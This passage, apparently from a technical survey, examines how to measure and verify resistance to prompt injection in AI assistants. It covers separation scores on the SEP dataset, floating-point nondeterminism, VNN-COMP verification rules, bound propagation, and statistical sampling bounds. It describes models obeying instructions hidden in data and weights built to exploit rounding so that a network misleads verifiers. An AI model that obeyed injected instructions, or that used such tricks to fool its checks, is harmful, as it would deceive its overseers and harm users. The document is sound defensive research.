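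They then connect ε to the number of tests that a spy needs. Suppose a certain result has probability 7/12 under program A and 2/3 under program B, so that ε is 1/12. A spy runs an unknown program n times and guesses whichever of the two has the closer probability. With 9 runs the guess is right about 60% of the time, and with 144 runs about 84%. In general, for a result with probability p, reaching 84% takes roughly

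n = 4p(1 − p)/ε²

runs. Halving ε makes the spy's job four times as long. For a result with probability near 50% and an ε of 0.001, the spy needs about a million runs.

This interpretation suits secrecy, where the attacker wants to learn which of two systems is running. It can badly understate the danger of prompt injection. An attacker who wants a forged payment only has to succeed once and doesn't need to tell two distributions apart. If the trusted system never makes the payment and the attacked one makes it with probability 0.001, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average.

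Their measure also works poorly for long texts, because it compares the probability of one result at a time. Suppose a model picks one of a million honest summaries at random, and under attack picks one of a million fraudulent ones. Each summary has probability one in a million, so ε is only 0.000001 even though the two sets do not overlap. Total variation distance is 1, because it compares the probabilities of whole sets of results, and the probability of getting a fraudulent summary rises from 0 to 1 under attack.

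### The separation score

Calculating total variation distance between whole responses is infeasible for a real language model, so researchers measure something simpler. Zverev and colleagues define a *separation score* for a model g that takes instructions and data as two arguments. They take a task s, some data d, and a *probe* x, which is a short unrelated instruction. They place the probe first with the data and then with the instructions, and compare the two output distributions:

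separation = average of dist( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ),

where dist is any measure of difference between distributions. A model that simply joined its two arguments into one text would score zero, because it could not tell where the probe had been. A high score is good, since a model should obey the probe among the instructions and treat it as text to work on among the data.

The score can be estimated from outputs alone by using a *witness*, a word that should appear only if the model follows the probe. In one test, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called, so the witness is "murder". GPT-4, with no special precautions, classified the paragraph as negative and then added that a group of crows is called a murder. Among the cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the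 instructions, the empirical score is the share where it does not appear when the probe is in the data. A separate utility score is the share of all cases where the model follows the probe when it is in the instructions.

The dataset, SEP, has 9,160 items. The researchers wrote 30 tasks by hand, used GPT-4 to expand them into 300 subtasks with texts to work on, and combined these with 100 handwritten pairs of probe and witness. They tested nine models with no precautions, then with a prompt chosen to explain which text was data. They also trained the open models on examples that rewarded ignoring the probe. Some of the results, with the separation score first and utility second, were:

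| Model | No precautions | Chosen prompt | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% / 84.8% | 30.8% / 86.2% | 97.0% / 69.2% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |

Across the seven open models, extra training raised average separation from 37.5% to 95.5% and cut average utility from 67.8% to 50%. Without precautions, larger models did not score better. Zverev and colleagues suggest that small models may have trouble carrying out two tasks at once, which would make them appear to separate instructions from data. GPT-4 with a chosen prompt is the exception to the general trade-off between separation and utility, but Zverev and colleagues warn that it may have had an advantage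 because it helped write the dataset.

The separation score measures a related but weaker property than the invariant. The invariant requires the reply to be close to a trusted result, whereas the score only requires it to be far from the reply of a model that obeys the probe. A model that produced nonsense whenever it found a probe in its data would score perfectly. The score is also an average over harmless probes that nobody optimised to succeed, so it supports at most a statistical claim. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on SEP, which means it still obeyed an instruction in the data in about 400 items. If each email carried such a probe and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 emails would be 62%.

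The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about current assistants. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes separating instructions from data in the model's architecture, still uses the method and the same 9,160 items. It also uses a second test of usefulness, in which GPT-4 judges how often a model's answers are preferable to GPT-3.5's.

### One prompt, many outputs

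On an ordinary server, the same prompt can give different outputs, even under greedy decoding. The trusted result may therefore not be the fixed reference we have assumed so far.

Computers store most real numbers approximately, in *floating point*, and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because floating point keeps too few digits to record the 0.1 in the larger number. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes varying outputs from language models to changes in batch size. Servers process many users' prompts together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, so each user's result depends on how busy the server is. The paper rejects the common explanation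 that outputs vary because the processors inside a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, since a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same outputs.

The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The most common text appeared 78 times. If a tester took that text as the trusted result and required identical wording, 922 of the 1,000 replies would fail with no attacker present.

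Goguen and Meseguer's exact noninterference fails in this example because other users' activity changes what each user sees. For PICO's invariant, the trusted result is constant only if the tester also keeps the hardware, software and batch size the same. Otherwise the tester should first measure how much trusted replies differ from one another. If a reply under attack differs by no more than that amount, the difference is not evidence that the attack had any effect.

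A server can also remove this variation by always adding numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 replies were identical. The method is slower, though. In a separate trial, 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the same work, for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that these methods do not make results identical across different types of chip.

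Differences between machines can be large. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 was about 9 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. BF16 stores only 7 bits of a number's fractional part, so values between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125. In the "know" and "have" example, the gap between the two logits changed by about 0.125, so a single rounding step at that scale would be enough to explain the different word. A change of that size would also be enough to overturn the reply's lead of 0.02 logits in the previous section's example, however high the gate.

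### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating point, so it computes a slightly different function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish *theoretical soundness*, which concerns the exact network, from *practical soundness*, which concerns the outputs the deployed network can produce. Verifiers often allow for rounding in their own calculations, but this only ensures that their results are correct for the exact network.

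An attacker who supplies the network's weights can exploit floating-point rounding. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1 in exact arithmetic and in 64-bit floating point, but 0 in 32-bit. Such a calculation can act as a hidden switch that changes the network's behaviour in one deployment and leaves it harmless in another. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or the order of operations, and these misled every verifier they tested. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the malicious behaviour doesn't occur there. Their stricter definition requires the property to hold for every output with positive probability in the deployment environment, and they argue that proving this takes far more computation.

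Networks that nobody has tampered with are at much less risk. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that uses Lipschitz constants and does its own calculations in exact fractions. Despite the certifier's cautious bounds, rounding errors led to false certificates for all three image classifiers he tried, but only for image changes of between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii for these models, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search starting from ordinary test images found none.

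He then altered the classifier of handwritten digits by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and cancelling the addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the change has almost no effect. In 32-bit floating point, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors become large compared with the values the network needs. The altered classifier was still 98.33% accurate on test images, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. He altered two other classifiers in the same way. Adding three million produced 204 false certificates for a classifier of clothing, and adding four million produced 370 for one of small colour photographs.

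Murray also notes that a network running in floating point is not a Lipschitz function at all, since rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. This means that PICO's assumption about the decoder fails for any decoder that runs in floating point. The theorem can be repaired by treating rounding separately. Let D̂ be the decoder as the machine computes it, and suppose somebody has proved that its output is never more than β from that of the exact decoder D on the inputs in question. If the mixture is within ε of the trusted encoding, then

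‖D̂(F(S,U)) − D̂(E_S(S))‖ ≤ Lε + 2β.

A better gate can reduce the first term, but 2β remains even as ε approaches zero. Murray's own certifier takes this approach, using a proved bound on how far rounding can move the outputs. It rejected every false certificate he had found, and on most of his models it certified almost as many inputs as before. His method covers simple layered networks, and a version for transformers would also have to bound the rounding errors in attention.

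### The VNN-COMP rule change

Rounding also makes it hard to decide whether a counterexample is real. This matters for the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), in which verification programs compete each year on a shared set of problems. For each problem, a program must either prove a property or produce an input that violates it. A program earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. If two programs give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

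*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that some counterexamples produced different outputs on different hardware, so they violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and one without.

A tolerance of this kind causes a separate problem if it applies to the inputs. Suppose a network outputs its input u unchanged, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1 for any u between 0 and 1. A verifier can prove this property. Another program submits u = 1.0000005 as a counterexample, and the judges accept it because the output exceeds 1 and the input is outside the permitted range by less than 10⁻⁶. The proof and the counterexample then both count as correct, although they contradict each other, because the tolerance has enlarged the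 input set and the property is false for the larger set.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the replacement rule in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the original specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input, on a CPU with fixed software versions, and check the output. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and can be used to penalise programs that claimed to have proved the property. If the output violates the property only with an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample is classed separately. It still earns full points but cannot be used to penalise those programs.

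The separate class exists because a genuine counterexample near the boundary can give a slightly different output in the organisers' software. Two programs that contradict each other can therefore still both avoid a penalty, but the judges no longer treat the borderline counterexample as proof that the property is false. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference output is itself a floating-point result. Using the same software for every check makes the verdict reproducible within the competition, but a counterexample very close to the boundary might receive a different verdict elsewhere.

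The same rule would work for PICO's invariant. An email is a sequence of characters, so checking whether it belongs to the input set requires no tolerance. If a verifier searches over the numbers that represent the email inside the network, it may find a violation at a point that corresponds to no text, which doesn't refute a property stated about emails. If rounding can change the measured difference d(U) by at most ρ, a measured difference above ε + ρ shows a violation, and one below ε − ρ shows that the property holds for that email. Anything in between should count as undecided.

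## Proving the invariant by computing bounds

A verifier can bound a network's output over a whole box of inputs, as it did for the small absolute-value network in the first section. In a larger network, it works layer by layer, computing limits on each layer's values that hold for every input in the box. If the limits on the final output satisfy the property, the property holds for every input in the box.

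### Two ways to bound one gate

Suppose PICO's gate reads two numbers, u₁ and u₂, from the representation of an email and computes

h₁ = ReLU(2u₁ − u₂), h₂ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1), α = sigmoid(3h₁ − 2h₂),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A known attack has the representation (1, 0.5). There h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0.5, so the score 3h₁ − 2h₂ is 3.5 and the gate is 0.971.

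The input set is the box of all points whose two numbers are each within r of the attack's. For simplicity, we assume the trusted and untrusted encodings are 10 apart everywhere in the box. The mixture then lies 10(1 − α) from the trusted encoding, and the invariant holds on the box if this distance never exceeds ε. In a real system, the verifier would also have to bound the encodings.

*Interval bound propagation* gives each number in the network a lower and an upper limit. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever the weight is negative. At r = 0.1, u₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and u₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, so

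- 2u₁ − u₂ lies between 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8,
- u₁ + u₂ − 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

Both are positive throughout, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The score is at least 3 × 1.2 − 2 × 0.7 = 2.2, the gate is at least 0.900, and the mixture lies at most 1.00 from the trusted encoding.

This bound is sound but loose, because interval propagation computes the range of each hidden unit separately even though the two units share their inputs. The lowest h₁ requires u₁ = 0.9 and the highest h₂ requires u₁ = 1.1, and no single email has both values.

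The remedy is to carry formulas forward instead of bare limits. Since neither ReLU changes anything in this box, the score is

3(2u₁ − u₂) − 2(u₁ + u₂ − 1) = 4u₁ − 5u₂ + 2,

and its minimum is 2.6, at the corner (0.9, 0.6). The exact minimum of the gate is therefore 0.931, and the distance is at most 0.69. If the tolerance is 0.8, intervals return "unknown" and the formula gives a proof. With that tolerance, intervals can certify boxes only up to a radius of about 0.081, although the property holds up to about 0.117.

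The property is false at r = 0.2. The point (0.8, 0.7) is a counterexample, with a score of 1.7, a gate of 0.846 and a distance of 1.54. Anyone can check it by evaluating the gate once, whereas accepting a proof requires trusting the verifier's code or checking every step.

Interval bounds get much looser in deeper networks, because each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits a verifier's work between two graphics chips and uses intervals for some hidden layers to reduce communication between them. On classifiers of handwritten digits, this loosened the lower bounds on the outputs by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. The bounds were still sound, but bounds that are off by hundreds will rarely prove anything about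 which label has the highest score.

### When a ReLU may be on or off

At r = 0.3, u₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and u₂ between 0.2 and 0.8. The input to the second ReLU now ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so the unit passes its input on for some emails and outputs zero for others. Such a unit is called *unstable*, and because of it the score no longer has one linear formula for the whole box.

CROWN, the method behind several leading verifiers, replaces the unstable unit with straight lines that enclose it. If the input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

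ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Here it gives h₂ ≤ (1.1/1.2)(u₁ + u₂ − 0.9). Because h₂ lowers the score, an upper limit on h₂ produces a lower limit on the score:

3h₁ − 2h₂ ≥ 4.17u₁ − 4.83u₂ + 1.65.

The minimum of this expression over the box is 0.7. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing unstable units with lines until only the original inputs remain. The resulting expression still reflects how every hidden unit depends on those inputs.

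Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so we can choose which one to use as the lower bound. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes. (Its α is a slope and is unrelated to PICO's gate.) Suppose we wanted an upper limit on the same gate, as we would for a box around an honest email. A slope of 0 for the second unit limits the score to 7.2, while a slope of 1 limits it to 6.2, which is the exact maximum.

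Even with the best lines, CROWN's bounds may be too loose to decide whether the invariant holds. *Branch and bound* then splits the problem into two branches, one with the second unit on and one with it off. When the unit is on, the score is 4u₁ − 5u₂ + 2, with a minimum of 0.8. When it is off, the score is 6u₁ − 3u₂, which is at least 1.8 anywhere in the box. Every input belongs to one of the two branches, so the score is never below 0.8.

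| Method at r = 0.3 | Lowest score | Lowest gate | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.4 | 0.401 | 5.99 |
| CROWN | 0.7 | 0.668 | 3.32 |
| CROWN after one split | 0.8 | 0.690 | 3.10 |

The verifier can therefore prove a tolerance of 3.2 only after the split. If the bounds in a branch are still too loose, it splits another unit and continues until it has proved every branch, found a counterexample or run out of time.

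We can tighten the lower limit for the off branch by using the condition that defines it, u₁ + u₂ − 1 ≤ 0, which the calculation above ignored. Adding a positive multiple of u₁ + u₂ − 1 can't raise the score on this branch, so the minimum of the sum is still a valid lower limit. Adding 3(u₁ + u₂ − 1) gives 9u₁ − 3, which is at least 3.3. β-CROWN uses the conditions from earlier splits in this way, and β is the multiplier, here 3. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the verifier then doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each branch, so a graphics chip can process thousands of branches in parallel.

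Memory is a practical limit. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units needed about 4 gigabytes for its weights and nearly 27 gigabytes while CROWN bounded a batch of 2,048 inputs. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took more memory than the weights.

### The worst case

Branch and bound always finishes on a ReLU network because each unit has only two cases, but the number of combinations can be impractically large. A network with 300 unstable units has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

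This growth probably can't be avoided entirely. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount. No known algorithm solves every problem in this class without taking time that grows exponentially with the problem's size in the worst cases, and most researchers believe that none exists.

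The proof converts a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of conditions, such as "x or y or z is true", can all be satisfied by one assignment of true and false. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(1 − x − y − z) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network can also detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these outputs zero, so a fast verifier for every ReLU network could solve every such puzzle quickly.

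This implies nothing about a typical network. VNN-COMP includes a set of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them in 2026.

Verifying transformers is at least as hard in the worst case as verifying ReLU networks. A transformer without normalisation whose attention layers contribute nothing is a ReLU network applied to each token, so the same puzzles can be built into it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin argue that smooth alternatives to ReLU, which many transformers use, are no easier, and say that their exact complexity is an open question. Verification can be harder still when inputs can have any length. Bollig's lecture notes cover a proof that the emptiness problem is undecidable for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. This means no algorithm can determine, for every such network,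 whether it accepts any input. A deployed language model, however, has a maximum input length, so the number of possible texts is finite and one could in principle try them all.

Attention also makes branch and bound less effective. A ReLU is exactly linear after a split, but attention multiplies one uncertain number by another, and a product stays nonlinear however often the verifier splits it. For example, if x and y both lie between −1 and 1, one of the best linear lower bounds on xy is −x − y − 1, which equals −1 when x and y are both zero, while the true product is 0. Splitting the ranges into smaller pieces shrinks this gap but never closes it. The verifier can still prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may keep splitting forever if the margin is very small.

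### What the 2026 competition solved

VNN-COMP shows what these methods achieve in practice. Each problem has a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark (a set of related problems) normally total at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. They scale each tool's points on a benchmark so that the best tool scores 100, which makes a benchmark with 18 problems count as much as one with 1,080.

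Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, won the main track with 2,344 out of 2,400 points. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. It also won in 2025 and, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, in each of the four years before that. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and received no penalties in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

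These are α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input set | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of 5 flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 pixel values, r = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | boxes in 30 dimensions | 418 | 662 | 0 |
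| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | regions in 6 dimensions | 68 | 12 | 0 |

ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When its creators first verified these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each.

The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify small photographs correctly about 60% of the time. The radius of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, so the label must stay the same when every pixel changes by at most one step. The benchmark also uses a kind of normalisation that is easier to verify than the transformers' usual one. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 problems undecided after 100 seconds each. The benchmark excludes images that a basic method could already verify, so this failure rate does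 not apply to images in general.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with about 2,000 times as many parameters as these transformers. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty because weights are fixed numbers, and multiplying by a fixed number loses no precision in CROWN. Difficulty depends on how many units could be either on or off across the allowed inputs, and on the kind of operation the units perform. VGG-16 uses ReLUs, and some of its properties let only one pixel vary, which leaves most units clearly on or clearly off. The transformers have products and exponentials, and all 3,072 of their inputs vary at once.

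The number of inputs also limits whether a verifier can split the input ranges and check each piece separately. With five inputs, it can cut each range into ten and check 100,000 small boxes, but the same approach would produce 10^3,072 boxes for 3,072 inputs.

By contrast, the LSNC-ReLU network, which controls a simulated drone, has only 275 parameters, but its properties cover wide regions of possible positions and speeds instead of a small neighbourhood of one point. PyRAT, which came third overall, proved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 properties but none of the 68 LSNC-ReLU properties that α,β-CROWN proved. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites an existing network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. This makes the property harder to verify without changing whether it is true.

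Training can also make verification easier. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN, given up to 1,000 seconds per image, timed out on only 5% of 60,000 properties. However, this training lowered the classifiers' accuracy. For the larger of two radii on a standard set of small photographs, they were right about 57% of the time, and the verifier could prove about 35% of all test images both correct and robust. A designer who wants a provable gate for PICO should therefore train the gate to be easier to verify, and expect it to make more mistakes on ordinary email.

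### Catching unsound verifiers

ACT, not α,β-CROWN, had the best result on the vision transformers. It reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than any other tool. ACT came tenth overall and received ten penalties on other benchmarks, which doesn't show that its 200 proofs are wrong. But the benchmark's designers had removed almost every image for which an attack could find a counterexample. With no known counterexamples, a program that always printed "proved" would get full marks, and Ladner and colleagues caution that a benchmark filtered this way may fail to expose an unsound verifier.

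SoundnessBench addresses this problem with networks and properties built together, some of which have planted counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Because these counterexamples are known in advance, they can show that a claimed proof is false even if every attack fails. The 2026 version has two ordinary ReLU networks and 60 properties.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalties |
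|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

The counterexamples were hard to find, since CORA found none and PyRAT found seven. The nine penalties in the table are harder to interpret because the competition counts incorrect verdicts and missing counterexamples together, and only an incorrect verdict can mean that a tool "proved" something false. The totals suggest that α,β-CROWN's one penalty was for a missing counterexample. Five tools each proved exactly 14 properties, so the other 46 are probably false, and α,β-CROWN refuted 45 of them.

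A tool can receive many penalties for a harmless reason. The new tool Agate received 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it submitted. SobolBox's penalties are more worrying. This tool runs the network on many sampled inputs, improves the most promising ones, and reports a property as true if all the resulting outputs satisfy it. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. On a benchmark of 21 image-generation problems, the two leading tools found 12 counterexamples. SobolBox found 10, reported 9 properties as true and received 2 penalties, as one would expect if two of those 9 properties were false.

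A security claim about an assistant would depend on the same kind of software. The safest remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition, but the 2026 rules did not require it. Until verifiers do this, agreement between independently written tools and a good record on problems with planted counterexamples are both useful evidence.

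### Why text is harder

The proof in the gate example covers only a small box around one known attack, but the invariant must hold for every hostile email. Verifiers can sometimes cover a network's whole input space. In the competition's cersyve benchmark, tools check whether a safety condition holds in every state of a simulated control system. Three tools settled all 12 problems, though those systems have only two to six inputs.

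Text has far more possibilities, about 10^255 for a short email of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only submit inputs and read outputs must, in the worst case, try a number of texts proportional to the size of the whole set. Suppose the verifier declares the property true without having tried some text w. It would also declare the property true of a second model that gives the same answers on everything it tried but breaks the property on w.

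The bound applies only to verifiers that treat the model as a black box. Anyone who can access a model only through a company's interface therefore cannot prove that the invariant holds for every input, unless they know something else about how the model works. CROWN reads the weights, so it can cover infinitely many inputs in one calculation.

Agarwal and colleagues propose to get around the problem by converting a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states for which good verification algorithms exist. Their construction covers only one-layer transformers, and the resulting automaton only approximates the transformer. The construction also starts from a table of the transformer's outputs on every input made by joining a beginning and an ending, each up to some maximum length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the table has about 16 billion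 entries if each half is at most one token long, and about 3 × 10^20 if each half is at most two. For now, this is a theoretical link between two fields and cannot be applied to a model that reads email.

Bound propagation needs a region of numbers, but an email is a sequence of symbols. Verifiers therefore usually work with an *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a word or sentence inside a model. safeNLP, the only text benchmark in the competition, uses sentences from two collections, one of people asking a chatbot whether it is human and one of medical questions. It adds variants of each sentence, made by changing letters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into an embedding, and the region to verify is the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the embeddings of all the sentence's variants. The property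 is that a small classifier gives every point in the box the sentence's correct label.

This resembles what PICO needs. If the sentences were attacks and the classifier were the gate, a proof would show that the gate stays high on every listed variant of an attack. But the box and the set of sentences differ in two ways.

The box contains points that represent no sentence. In two dimensions, for example, the smallest box around variants at (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1), which may not be the embedding of any text. In 30 dimensions a box has about a billion corners, and the designers drew each box around a limited number of variants. A proof is still valid despite these extra points, because a property that holds for the whole box holds for every sentence in it. But a counterexample may be one of these points, and a violation at a point that matches no text doesn't refute a property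 about emails. Each of the 662 safeNLP counterexamples is a list of 30 numbers, and no one knows whether an attacker could write an email with that embedding.

Paraphrases can also fall outside the box, which covers only the variants the designers generated and any others that happen to land inside. An attacker can phrase the instruction in a way nobody anticipated, and if that phrasing falls outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to it. A larger box would catch more paraphrases, but it would also include more points that correspond to no text and probably some honest sentences, for which a useful gate's output has to stay low. Missing paraphrases is the more serious defect for security, because it leaves attacks outside the proof.

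A designer can avoid the first problem, though not the second, by defining the set as the texts that result from specific word changes. If each of 20 words may stay as it is or change to one of four listed synonyms, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible texts. A verifier can cover all these texts at once by drawing one small box for each word. A counterexample from the boxes may still match no text, but anyone can now check exactly whether an email belongs to the set. safeNLP's designers cite several studies that verified small language classifiers against word substitutions. Such a set suits accidental variation better than attack, because an attacker has no reason to use only the listed synonyms.

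safeNLP also leaves Sentence-BERT outside the proof. The network that the tools verify has 4,000 parameters and begins where the embedding ends. To prove something about emails, a verifier would have to start from the tokens and follow them through the embedding model, which is itself a transformer and is far larger than the vision transformers that left α,β-CROWN with 77 undecided problems.

### The largest transformers so far

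The largest unmodified transformer with published bounds of this kind appears to be the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test of whether the model's next token stays the same when its internal numbers change slightly. Bounding the scores of all 50,257 possible tokens directly would take too much computation, so the method approximates how the network responds to small changes and adds a margin for the approximation error.

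The margin is the weak point because it depends on a constant that the researchers estimated from experiments and multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of cases at a radius of 0.002, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and the researchers found no wrong certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller model. They looked for errors with random samples and attacks. This is good evidence, but it isn't a proof under the definition of soundness used here, because nothing guarantees that the factor is large enough for other inputs.

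The radius is also very small. Replacing one word of an email almost certainly moves the embedding by much more than 0.002, so these certificates cover only slight numerical disturbances, not different emails. They concern only one token, so a guarantee for a whole reply would need a proof for every token.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model so that its properties can be proved. The researchers found a small mechanism for handling quotation marks in a model of GPT-2's size and replaced it with a short symbolic program. They then used automated solvers to prove several properties of the mechanism, including a form of invariance, on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2. One could also check 1,280 prompts by running the model on them, so the solvers add most where the claim covers a continuous range of internal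 values around each prompt.

These records may soon be broken. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 proposal for a method aimed at large GPT models. Better bounds would help tighten the calculations and reduce the computation needed for branching. But someone would still have to define the set of hostile emails, because without that definition a verifier has no region to bound.

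## Estimating the invariant by sampling and by enumerating responses

A tester who can't compute bounds can still run the model many times and count failures. This works for networks of any size, including those with attention, but the result is a statistical claim, not a guarantee for every input.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a tester draws 300 emails independently from a distribution P, gives each to the assistant, and finds no violation. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The exact bound is

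p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to 1.57%. Establishing a limit of p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million.

This is the one-sided form of the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a standard confidence interval for an unknown probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form, which also bounds the rate from below and gives a slightly weaker upper limit of 1.22% for the same 300 trials. The paper also applies the interval to a different source of chance, by sampling many responses to one fixed prompt. The results depend on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. In the paper's example, the model gave no harmful responses at a temperature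 of 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a bound measured at one temperature doesn't carry over to another.

Sampling emails from P bounds the average failure rate over P. Sampling responses to one email bounds the failure rate for that email, even if an attacker wrote it, but not for other emails the attacker could send. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1% for every one of 1,000 emails, the tester can allow each bound a 0.005% chance of being wrong. This takes 986 failure-free responses per email, or almost a million runs in total.

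The bound for P also applies, in weaker form, to attackers whose distribution of emails is close to P. If no email is more than five times as likely to come from the attacker as from P, the attacker's success rate is at most five times the bound, or 5%. But an attacker who has found one email that works will send it every time. If P produces that email with probability 10^−12, the multiplier is 10^12, and the bound no longer limits the attacker's success rate.

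### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used random samples to get a guarantee against inputs that an attacker chooses. They replaced a classifier f with a system that adds random noise to many copies of an image x, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Let the noise be Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and suppose that f gives the label A to a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed system then returns A for every input within a Euclidean distance of

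r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

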